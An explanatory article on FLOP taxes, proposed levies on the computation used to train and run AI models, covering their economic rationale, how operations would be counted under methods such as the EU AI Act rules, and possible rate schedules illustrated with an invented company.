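# FLOP taxes: taxing the computation used to train and run AI

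## What a FLOP tax is and what it is meant to do

A FLOP tax is a proposed tax on the computation that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, which the industry calls "compute". It is named after the floating-point operation, or FLOP, the basic step of arithmetic that AI chips perform, and the amount owed would depend on how many of these operations a company's computers carried out. A FLOP tax is one kind of compute tax, a broader category that also includes charges on chips, data centres and cloud services. However, Squire Patton Boggs' *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?*, a law firm's guide for companies, uses the two terms interchangeably.

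### Operations, training, inference and tokens

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation in which each number has a few significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one FLOP. Large AI models need so many FLOP that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

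A FLOP total measures an amount of computation, but it is easy to confuse with a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute in AI regulation, defines training compute as the number of operations over the whole training process and distinguishes it from the number a machine can execute per second. A chip that runs steadily at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. A chip half as fast needs two days for the same work, and a FLOP tax would charge both owners the same amount.

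Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A developer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters. Training also includes later stages such as fine-tuning on narrower material and reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer's training cost does not depend on how many people later use the model.

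Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. Every question to a chatbot and every step of a software agent requires more computation, so the total grows with use. If the model were a factory, a training tax would fall on its construction and an inference tax on its output.

A token is the unit of text or other data that a language model reads and writes, often part of a word. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) puts the training data of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, at about 240 billion tokens and that of Meta's later Llama 3 at 15 trillion. Providers commonly bill customers by the token. Larger models generally perform more operations per token, so the number of tokens alone does not determine the number of FLOP.

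### The vocabulary of taxation

The tax base is what a government measures and taxes, such as income, litres of petrol or, for a FLOP tax, operations. The rate is the charge on that base, either a fixed sum per unit, such as a dollar amount per 10^18 FLOP, or a percentage of a price. A tax on one specific good or activity, such as tobacco or gambling, is called an excise, so a FLOP tax would be an excise on computation.

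The company that pays a FLOP tax to the government may not be the one that bears its cost. A cloud provider that owes the tax can raise its prices, and its customers can then raise theirs. Economists call the final distribution of the burden the incidence of the tax.

Taxes also prevent some trades. Suppose a laboratory would pay up to $105 for a computation that costs a data centre $100 to supply. A $10 tax stops the sale, so the two lose the $5 of benefit they would have shared, and the government collects nothing. Deadweight loss is the sum of all such lost benefits. If supply and demand are straight lines, a tax of *t* per unit cuts sales by *bt*, where *b* is a constant, and the loss is ½*bt*². Doubling the rate therefore quadruples the loss. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) uses this rule against compute taxes in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. He argues that a narrow base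 needs a high rate to raise much money, and that the loss climbs fastest at high rates.

The reasoning changes if an activity harms people outside the transaction. Some of the sales that a tax prevents would then have done more harm than good. A corrective tax aims to make the buyer and seller take that harm into account. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. Its ideal rate equals the harm that one more unit does to others. A tax at that rate prevents only those sales whose benefit is less than the cost of production plus the harm to others.

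### Taxing the chips or taxing the computation

A government can tax computing equipment or the computation it performs. Suppose two firms each own a thousand identical chips, but one keeps them busy 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Both firms would pay the same under an annual tax per chip. Under a tax per FLOP, the busier firm would pay four times as much, and a firm would owe nothing on an idle chip.

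In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) class a tax on computing resources or hardware as a tax on capital, which discourages investment. They class a tax on tokens or compute use as a consumption tax, provided it falls only on final consumers. They prefer the consumption tax for raising revenue as long as people remain the main consumers in the economy. They mostly reserve the capital tax for a more distant future in which autonomous AI systems absorb much of the economy's output themselves.

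A FLOP tax fits awkwardly into that scheme. It is a tax on a flow, but many of the operations it would count are part of production, as when a developer trains a model or a business uses one to serve its customers. Unless the law exempted those uses, the tax would lower the return on owning chips and so act much like a tax on capital. If the law did exempt them, the tax would fall only on consumers. Albrecht observes that this would be an ordinary sales tax on AI services, and he would not call it a compute tax.

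### Three purposes

The purpose that dominates the political debate is to replace revenue. Modern governments live largely off paid work. The US Congressional Budget Office expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 against $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If AI takes over work that people now do for wages, the larger of those sums shrinks. Korinek and Lockwood prove a stark version of the point: as capital's share of income approaches one, the most that any tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of token taxes, give the ceiling as

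(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. With ε at 0.5, a rise in α from 0.4 to 0.9 brings the ceiling down from about 46 per cent of output to under 10.

The formula shows what happens if labour's share collapses, but it does not predict a collapse. The Budget Office acknowledged in 2024 that new kinds of work might make up for what AI displaces. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government that income and consumption will still exist and that governments already know how to tax both. Even if AI does threaten the tax base, it does not follow that compute is the right thing to tax instead. Korinek takes displacement seriously, but he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Albrecht, that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money".

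Another purpose is to charge for harms. Data centres can push up electricity bills for people who live near them. Faivre and Cen cite the utility AEP Ohio, which told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. They also count catastrophic risk from the most advanced models as a possible harm to outsiders, though they concede that its size is speculative. A corrective tax needs a figure for the damage, and supporters have made only a weak case for one. Albrecht argues that the correct rate might even be negative, a subsidy, because cheap computation helps firms and researchers who had no part in producing it, though he doubts that anyone knows enough to set one.

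The remaining purpose is to slow the development of frontier models (the most capable of their time), or at least to monitor it. A high enough tax on very large training runs would make some of them not worth doing. Even a tiny tax would require companies to report how much computation they use, which would give the government a regular record of who is training what. The revenue could also pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen report that for fiscal year 2026 Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the national standards institute, NIST, with up to $10 million for its centre for AI standards work.

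These aims call for different taxes. Suppose an insurer replaces 300 claims handlers with a language model running in a data centre two states away. A treasury that wants to recover the lost payroll tax should tax inference, which grows as the insurer automates. A tax on training would miss the insurer, because another company trained the model, perhaps years earlier and abroad. The data centre also strains the local grid, which harms its neighbours. A tax meant to address that harm should vary by location, because a uniform rate per FLOP would overcharge computation where power is plentiful and undercharge it where the grid is strained. A legislator who fears the next frontier model would exempt the insurer and put a steep rate on the largest training runs, hoping that companies abandon some of them. The more runs they abandon, the less money the tax raises.

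Faivre and Cen similarly conclude that a tax belongs close to the customer when harm grows with use, and close to the developer when the harm comes from the model's existence.

### Why regulators look to compute

AI development needs data, algorithms and computation. Data and algorithms can be copied and sent across a border in seconds, but computation requires chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computation practical to regulate. It is detectable, because a large cluster of chips fills buildings and draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a government or supplier can deny chips to a particular buyer, and quantifiable, because inspectors can count them. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with very few firms able to design or make the most advanced chips. Cloud companies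 already record how much computation each customer uses, and Irwin and colleagues would base their proposed tax audits on those records.

The argument is stronger for a tax on chips than for a tax on operations. An inspector can count the processors in a warehouse but can't tell from the outside how many FLOP they performed last year, and would have to rely on records from the companies that would owe the tax.

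### From robot taxes to the debate of 2026

The FLOP tax grew out of the robot tax. In 2018 Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider argued that tax systems encourage employers to replace workers with machines, because wages are subject to payroll taxes while investment in equipment often qualifies for deductions. They and others suggested ways to make the tax treatment more equal, such as taxing firms that automate and lay off staff, or ending deductions for automation. South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, changed a tax credit for investment in automation but did not tax robots themselves.

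From the start, proposals to tax robots have had trouble defining a robot. In 2026, Holtz-Eakin was still asking Bloomberg Government, "What counts as one robot?" A FLOP tax avoids that question by counting operations, which are the same whatever machine performs them. But a statute would still have to define which operations are taxed. Albrecht asks, for example, whether a chip rendering a video game would owe the tax too.

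In 2023 several writers proposed taxing the training of AI models, and some gave formulas for the rate. The concern had shifted from factory jobs to the dangers of the models themselves. Few people outside specialist circles took much notice at first, but by June 2026 the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang was campaigning for a compute tax, and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson had called it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", as Albrecht reports with dismay. Some supporters want the money to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that this plan rests on overconfident forecasts.

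Elected politicians have mostly proposed taxing something other than FLOPs. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise on the energy that data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Representative Greg Casar called for a tax on tokens and later introduced a bill for one in the U.S. Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that a tax would slow American development and send it elsewhere.

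As of early December 2026, no government appears to have enacted a tax counted in FLOP. The best evidence is *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), an October inventory of taxes that American governments have adopted, proposed or could adopt. It lists charges on electricity, water, cloud computing, computer equipment and tokens, but none on operations. No comparable inventory covers the rest of the world. However, Bloomberg Government found in May that countries keen to tax AI had yet to work out what to measure, and Squire Patton Boggs discusses the FLOP tax only as something a government might one day introduce. European Union law uses FLOP to decide which models carry extra safety duties, not to tax them.

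Two American measures come fairly close to a FLOP tax. Virginia's legislature has approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The Make AI Work for Americans Act, described in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), would create a federal trust fund for workers and put a price on "computational processing". But the bill defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data, a choice that the tax commentator Leahey (2026) calls odd. The number of operations performed on 10 kilobytes differs enormously between a small program and a giant model.

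Opponents have started drafting their own laws. *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), targets taxes that treat AI-related computing power, development or deployment less favorably than comparable technologies. A state FLOP tax limited to AI would probably conflict with it.

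## Counting the floating-point operations that would be taxed

A law that taxed FLOP would have to specify how companies should count them. Engineers estimate the number either from the design of the model and the amount of text it processes, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two estimates for the same model are usually within a factor of two of each other. That is close enough for research, but under a tax, the choice of method could double a company's bill.

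### Counting from the model

A language model consists mostly of large grids of parameters. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. One multiplication and one addition make 2 FLOP per parameter, so running a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × *N* × *D*.

Training starts with the same calculation, which engineers call the forward pass. The computer then compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer of the model, and the other works out how to adjust the parameters in the current layer. Together they add 4 FLOP per parameter,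 which brings the total to 6:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Both formulas leave out some arithmetic. The largest omission is usually in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it, where the work grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* compares the shortcut with a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. Meta trained that model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and the gap would be wider for one trained mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

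*N* is the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its specialised subnetworks, called experts, so the parameters in the other experts add no computation for that token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 200 billion of them at a time therefore needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 200 billion. A tax assessor who put the total parameter count into the formula would overcharge the owner tenfold.

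Fernhill, an invented AI company, will supply the worked figures from here on. It trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Fernhill then sells access to the model, which processes a trillion tokens a day. That includes both the text customers send and the text they get back, because both pass through the model. Each token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP, so inference takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or about 1.5 × 10^26 a year. After 150 days, Fernhill has used more computation to run the model than it used to train it.

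### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × maximum speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of their maximum speed that chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for training language models.

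Suppose Fernhill's chips have a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieve 40 per cent of it. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and the training run takes about 42 million chip-hours, or 87 days on 20,000 chips.

A tax authority might prefer to ignore utilisation because it would have to get the rate from the company, whereas it can find a chip's maximum speed in the manufacturer's data sheet and count the hours from billing records. But if it counted every hour at maximum speed, Fernhill's training run would come to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 2.5 times the real figure. The overcount could be larger for inference, because a model writes its answers one token at a time, which often leaves the chips waiting for data from memory. If Fernhill's chips averaged 10 per cent utilisation while serving customers, the authority would tax ten times as many operations as they performed.

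Sources disagree even about a chip's maximum speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at close to 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, give 1.3 × 10^14 for the same chip and number format, less than a seventh as much. The lower figure probably describes the chip's general-purpose circuits, and the higher one its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, which perform most of the operations in AI. A statute would have to specify which figure to use.

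*Training Compute Thresholds* found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. It proposes that companies report both estimates and that regulators use the average. A large gap between the estimates would also suggest that the company had left something out.

A tax based on the model-based count would require developers to disclose the number of parameters and the size of the training data, which many treat as trade secrets. The chip-based count reveals less, but it can't separate two programs that share a chip. That would be a problem if the law taxed training and inference at different rates and a company ran both on the same chips.

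### The European counting rules

The European Union's AI Act already requires some companies to count their FLOP. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable, and it places extra safety duties on the providers of such models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the FLOP, and they are the nearest thing to an official manual for a FLOP tax.

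Providers may use either method, or any other, as long as they record their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. The European Commission allows this much error partly because providers may have to estimate the total before training ends.

A 30 per cent margin of error matters little for deciding whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP. If Fernhill reported 6 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.2 to 7.8 × 10^25, which is all above the threshold. Under a tax on each operation, however, the company would owe nearly twice as much at the top of that range as at the bottom.

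Such errors arise easily. One of the Commission's worked examples estimates the training compute of an unnamed language model at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 hours of H100 time and an assumed 50 per cent utilisation. If the chips had achieved 30 per cent, the answer would have been about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, which outside experts wrote for the Commission's research service, would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of total compute. For a company of Fernhill's size, that could exempt up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold.

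The European Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. For models below the top tier, it counts only the computation that directly updates the parameters. A model that can generate text, images or audio normally falls under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models once that narrower count passes 10^23 FLOP.

The counting method doesn't appear to have changed since 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, still gives the figure of 10^23. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers that break the rules, so a careless count can now lead to a fine. The 10^25 threshold is less settled. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year.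 But according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission had still not committed to an update in April, even though experts and EU governments had asked for one.

### Number formats, sparsity and repeated work

Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving the length typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. If Fernhill trained its model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, it would perform the same 6 × 10^25 FLOP in about half the time.

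The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the number format. *Training Compute Thresholds* supports this approach because a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of FLOP at 16 bits.

US export controls on advanced chips offer a precedent for weighting operations by the length of the numbers they use. Since 2023, the controls have rated each chip by its "total processing performance", which is its maximum speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the length halves, so the score stays the same.

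A tax could use this idea and charge half as much for an 8-bit operation as for a 16-bit one. Fernhill's training run would then count as 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit format but 3 × 10^25 in 8-bit. At a given utilisation, the company would owe the same for an hour of chip time in either format, so the weighted tax would behave much like a tax on chip-hours. This suits a government concerned about the use of physical resources, while counting all operations equally suits one concerned about what the finished model can do.

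The export rules also cover operations on whole numbers, which a tax on only floating-point operations would miss. Companies often convert a finished model's parameters to short integers to make it run faster. If the arithmetic were also done in integers, Fernhill could serve the same customers with far fewer taxable operations. A statute could close this gap by taxing every multiplication and addition in an AI model, whatever the number format.

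The training formula is harder to apply to more radical designs such as BitNet, an experimental type of model that replaces most multiplications with simple additions. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that the 6 in the formula might fall to as little as 0.16 for a large BitNet model, but it gets that number by dividing 6 by the saving in energy. The result reflects electricity use rather than the number of operations, because an addition still counts as one FLOP however little power it uses.

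Sparsity raises a similar question on a smaller scale. Some Nvidia chips can skip half of a model's parameters if its developer has set them to zero in a regular pattern. Under the expert study's method, only the operations on the remaining parameters would count, as with mixture-of-experts models. The data sheets for these chips also list a maximum speed for sparse calculations, which is twice the normal one. An assessor who used the sparse speed for an ordinary model would double the count.

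Chips also repeat some calculations. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. If it recalculates all of them, it performs the forward pass twice, and the count rises from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter for each token. Fernhill's chips would then perform 8 × 10^25 FLOP to produce the same model.

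The Commission lets providers leave out these repeated operations. Whether the chip-based formula includes them depends on how utilisation is defined. Engineers commonly quote a version that counts only the operations the model requires. If Fernhill's 40 per cent is such a figure and its software recalculates everything, the chips are running at about 53 per cent of their maximum speed. A tax intended to cover the strain on the electricity grid should include the repeated operations, because they use power like any others.

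### Failed runs, reinforcement learning and borrowed models

The European rules assign operations to a particular model because the AI Act regulates models. A tax could instead charge a company one rate for every operation its chips perform. Nobody would then need to decide which model an operation belonged to, or whether it was part of training or inference. Those questions would affect the bill only if training had its own rate, or if the tax started above a threshold for each model.

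Developers run many experiments before the final training run and abandon some of them. The Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through the lessons people learn from it, so exploratory research does not count. That is reasonable for a rule meant to identify capable models, because an abandoned experiment adds nothing to the released model's parameters. But a tax with this exclusion would leave out computation that uses the same chips and electricity, and it would encourage companies to describe as much of their work as possible as exploratory.

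Breakdowns during a successful run matter much less. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but *Training Compute Thresholds* cites an estimate that the failures lowered utilisation by only 1 per cent.

Reinforcement learning complicates the model-based formula. The model first writes attempts at a task, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the same as when it serves a customer. Training the model on those attempts takes another 6. Suppose the model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Writing the answers then takes 200 FLOP for every 60 used in training. Applying the usual formula to the training tokens alone would count only 60 of every 260 FLOP.

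The imbalance was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move during practice and about 10^11 to learn from it. The expert study would count both, because the practice games depended on the model's abilities at that moment and would have been of little use for training a different model. The Commission's general rule also covers this kind of computation, but providers may leave out the computation that trains a separate model to score the attempts.

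*Training Compute Thresholds* and the Commission differ on synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has written. *Training Compute Thresholds* would exclude the computation used to produce it if other developers could reuse the data. It argues that such data resembles text written by people, and that an inspector would struggle to tell whether a model had produced it, and which one. The Commission includes this computation unless the data is publicly accessible. It also counts rejected samples, so a developer that generates 100 and keeps ten must count the computation for all 100. Under a tax, a company could reduce its training total by publishing the data. If the law also taxed inference, it would have to specify whether the training or inference rate applied to generating synthetic data, so that the company didn't pay both.

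Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Say Fernhill trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of what the teacher's training took. But if the teacher has to process all those tokens to produce the student's training targets, that takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the student's own training. The expert study would count the teacher's computation during distillation but not its original training, which the Commission doesn't require providers to count either. If they had to, the student's total would include the teacher's 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a tax on each model's total would charge Fernhill twice for the same operations.

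Customers often adapt a model that someone else has trained. A hospital software firm that fine-tuned Fernhill's model on a billion tokens would perform about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the original training. If it froze most of the parameters and trained only a small add-on, the count would fall by about a third, to roughly 4 FLOP per parameter for each token, because the firm would not have to calculate changes to the frozen parameters.

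The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU's rules, a firm that modifies a model becomes legally responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Fernhill's model, that threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model is in the top tier and the firm can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

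This is a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but it would be a poor rule for a tax. A company could use 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Fernhill's model and owe nothing, while another that used 1.1 × 10^25 to train a new model of its own would owe the full tax. Charging each company for the operations it performs itself would avoid this.

The tax on most fine-tuning would be tiny, and it would be a poor measure of how much the model had changed. When the Allen Institute for AI adapted a 405-billion-parameter model to people's preferences, the final stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original training. That stage still raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

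### How compute divides between training, experiments and inference

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their computation, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Only a minority of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of models OpenAI released, and most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

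These figures are in dollars rather than FLOP, and they describe one company in 2024. But if the pattern still holds, a tax that copied the EU's exclusion of exploratory work would miss much of the computation used to develop AI.

To make a rough estimate of the FLOP used for inference, Bornstein and Bedi assume that OpenAI's model has 500 billion parameters and that an average query and its answer total 750 tokens. The 2 × *N* × *D* formula then gives 7.5 × 10^14 FLOP per query. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that is about 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, which they round to 10^27. They expect the largest training runs to reach about the same size soon, so on their figures a year of serving customers takes roughly as much computation as training one frontier model.

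The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. OpenAI hasn't published the number of active parameters, and a mixture-of-experts design could make it much smaller than 500 billion. The length of a query is just as uncertain. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats the computation as directly proportional to the number of tokens in those steps. Harder questions don't always take more tokens. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens on a simple problem and 817 on a harder one that contained it. Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge that 750 tokens is probably too low for reasoning models. At 7,500 tokens per query, a year of inference would take about 7 × 10^27 FLOP.

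Fernhill trains one model and serves it for a year. Training and serving together take about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, not counting any experiments, and training makes up 29 per cent of that. If Fernhill sold the same model for a second year and trained nothing new, its chips would perform another 1.5 × 10^26 operations for customers, but a tax on training alone would raise nothing from it that year.

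## Setting the rate, the threshold and the taxpayer

Once a government has chosen how to count FLOP, it still has to decide what rate to charge, how much computation to leave untaxed, and which company owes the tax.

### What ten cents would cost Fernhill

Suppose Fernhill rents its chips for $2 an hour each. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^18 FLOP cost about $1.39. A tax of $0.10 per 10^18 FLOP would add about 7 per cent to that cost. Fernhill would owe $6 million on the training run, which takes $83 million of chip time. It would owe $40,000 a day on inference, or about $15 million a year, which comes to $0.04 per million tokens.

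Both prices are illustrative, and $2 is now on the low side. Nvidia's H100 is about as fast as Fernhill's chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The same tax would add about 5 per cent to the actual price and 4 per cent to the advertised one. The market has also been volatile. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40 per cent. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden glut.

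The 7 per cent also depends on how busy the chips are. If Fernhill's chips averaged only 10 per cent utilisation while serving customers, 10^18 FLOP of inference would cost $5.56, and the tax would add less than 2 per cent. A tax per operation therefore adds a larger percentage to the costs of companies that keep their chips busier.

### Flat, stepped and rising rates

A flat schedule taxes every operation at the same rate. Most proposals would spare small users, which a law can do with an allowance or a threshold. Under an allowance of 10^25 FLOP, a company pays only for operations beyond the first 10^25, whereas under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a company that exceeds it pays for all its operations.

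A stepped schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band. For example, a law might charge nothing on the first 10^25 FLOP, $0.10 per 10^18 FLOP from there to 5 × 10^25, and $0.50 per 10^18 FLOP beyond that. A faster-than-proportional schedule instead raises the average rate continuously as the run gets larger. In the example below, the tax is $1 million at 10^25 FLOP and grows with the square of the run's size, so doubling the run quadruples the tax.

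| Training run (FLOP) | Chip time at $2 an hour | Flat | Allowance | Threshold | Stepped | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | $12.5m | $0.9m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.8m |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | $15.3m | $1.1m | $0.1m | $1.1m | $0.1m | $1.2m |
| 6 × 10^25 (Fernhill) | $83m | $6m | $5m | $6m | $9m | $36m |
| 10^27 | $1.4bn | $100m | $99m | $100m | $479m | $10bn |

A developer planning the run in the second row could cut it by a tenth, finish just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold and avoid the entire $1.1 million tax. Under an allowance, the same cut would save only $0.1 million. Faivre and Cen warn that companies near such a cutoff may restructure or relabel their work instead of reducing it in proportion to the tax.

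The squared schedule would tax small runs very little, but on a run of 10^27 FLOP the tax would be seven times the cost of the chips. Unlike a flat tax, it would also let a developer owe less by splitting its computation between separate models. The tax on two models of 3 × 10^25 FLOP each would total $18 million, half of what Fernhill owes for one model of 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Taxing training more heavily than inference encourages developers to shift work to inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after its release, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 FLOP of training if the model reasons for longer or samples many answers. The existing legal thresholds that the paper surveys depend only on training compute, so a tax modelled on them would not tax the inference that replaced training.

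### The 2023 proposals

One formula proposed in 2023 would tax a model according to its size and its training data. In its simplest form, a developer who takes a model with *P* parameters from *D*₁ bytes of training data to *D*₂ bytes owes

tax = Φ(*D*₂) − Φ(*D*₁), where Φ(*D*) = max(γ × *P* × *D* − cap, 0).

The rate γ varies with the type of data, because an image takes up far more bytes than a sentence. The "cap" is an allowance in dollars that exempts small models. The proposal called this a data tax, but the usual formula for training compute is also based on *P* × *D*, so for a given type of data the tax is close to a FLOP tax with an allowance.

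The proposal included no allowance and set γ so that a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion. By its estimate, that is 200 times the cost of training. At the same rate, a program that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would owe 73 cents. But the 45 terabytes is hard to reconcile with Faivre and Cen's figure of 240 billion tokens for GPT-3, a model of the same size. At about four bytes per token, 240 billion tokens is roughly one terabyte, which would reduce the tax to about $21 million. A statute that based the tax on data would have to specify whether to count the text a developer collects or the text the model processes.

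The subtraction in the formula is for models trained in stages. A company that continues someone else's training pays only for the data it adds, but the earlier data still count against the allowance, so splitting training into many short sessions doesn't avoid the tax. A developer also can't change one parameter of a finished model and call it new, because under the proposal a model is new only if its parameters start from random or constant values.

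Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, argued for a steeper schedule, with a tax on training that rises more than proportionally with model size, compute and data. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who had suggested a small tax on each call to a language model to discourage people from leaving AI systems running unattended. Mowshowitz objected that a fixed tax per call would push customers towards fewer, longer calls and towards the most powerful model available, since each call would have to be worth the tax. It would also fall on everyday use, where he saw relatively little danger, instead of the training of larger models, which worried him most. If governments also taxed use, he wanted that tax to be proportional to compute.

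Mowshowitz gave no rates. A schedule based on his idea would probably need to tax only compute. Training compute already grows with model size multiplied by the amount of data, so separate rising charges on compute, model size and data would count the same growth more than once.

The data-tax proposal also considers steeper curves but argues against them. Suppose regulators believe that a dangerous model needs a certain number of parameters, and they set the tax at that size to a prohibitive $1 trillion. If someone then builds an equally dangerous model half as large, a proportional tax would still charge $500 billion, but an exponential one might charge only $1 million. A steeper curve spares harmless models better, but it requires regulators to know more accurately where the danger begins. They don't know this very precisely, which favours a gentler curve or frequent revision.

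One critic of the data tax suggested taxing only new models with at least 30 per cent as many parameters as the largest existing one, because the first company to build a model of a given power adds more risk than those that later match it. If the same rule were applied to compute and the largest existing run had used 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fernhill would then owe $3 million at the flat rate if the levy covered only compute above the threshold. Once someone trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and Fernhill could repeat its own run tax-free.

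Such a threshold would never go out of date, but a company's bill would depend on what its rivals had trained, which they might keep secret. The law would need to fix the figure in advance, perhaps once a year from confidential returns. A moving threshold would also not suit people who think a model above a certain absolute size is dangerous, however many others exist.

### What cheaper chips do to a fixed charge

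A fixed charge per FLOP would tend to grow heavier over time because computation keeps getting cheaper, whereas inflation gradually erodes most fixed excises, such as a charge per litre of petrol. If 10^18 FLOP cost $1.39, a tax of $0.10 on them would be 7 per cent of the cost. If that cost fell by 30 per cent a year, it would be about 23 cents after five years, and the same tax would be 43 per cent of it. After ten years the tax would be about two and a half times the cost.

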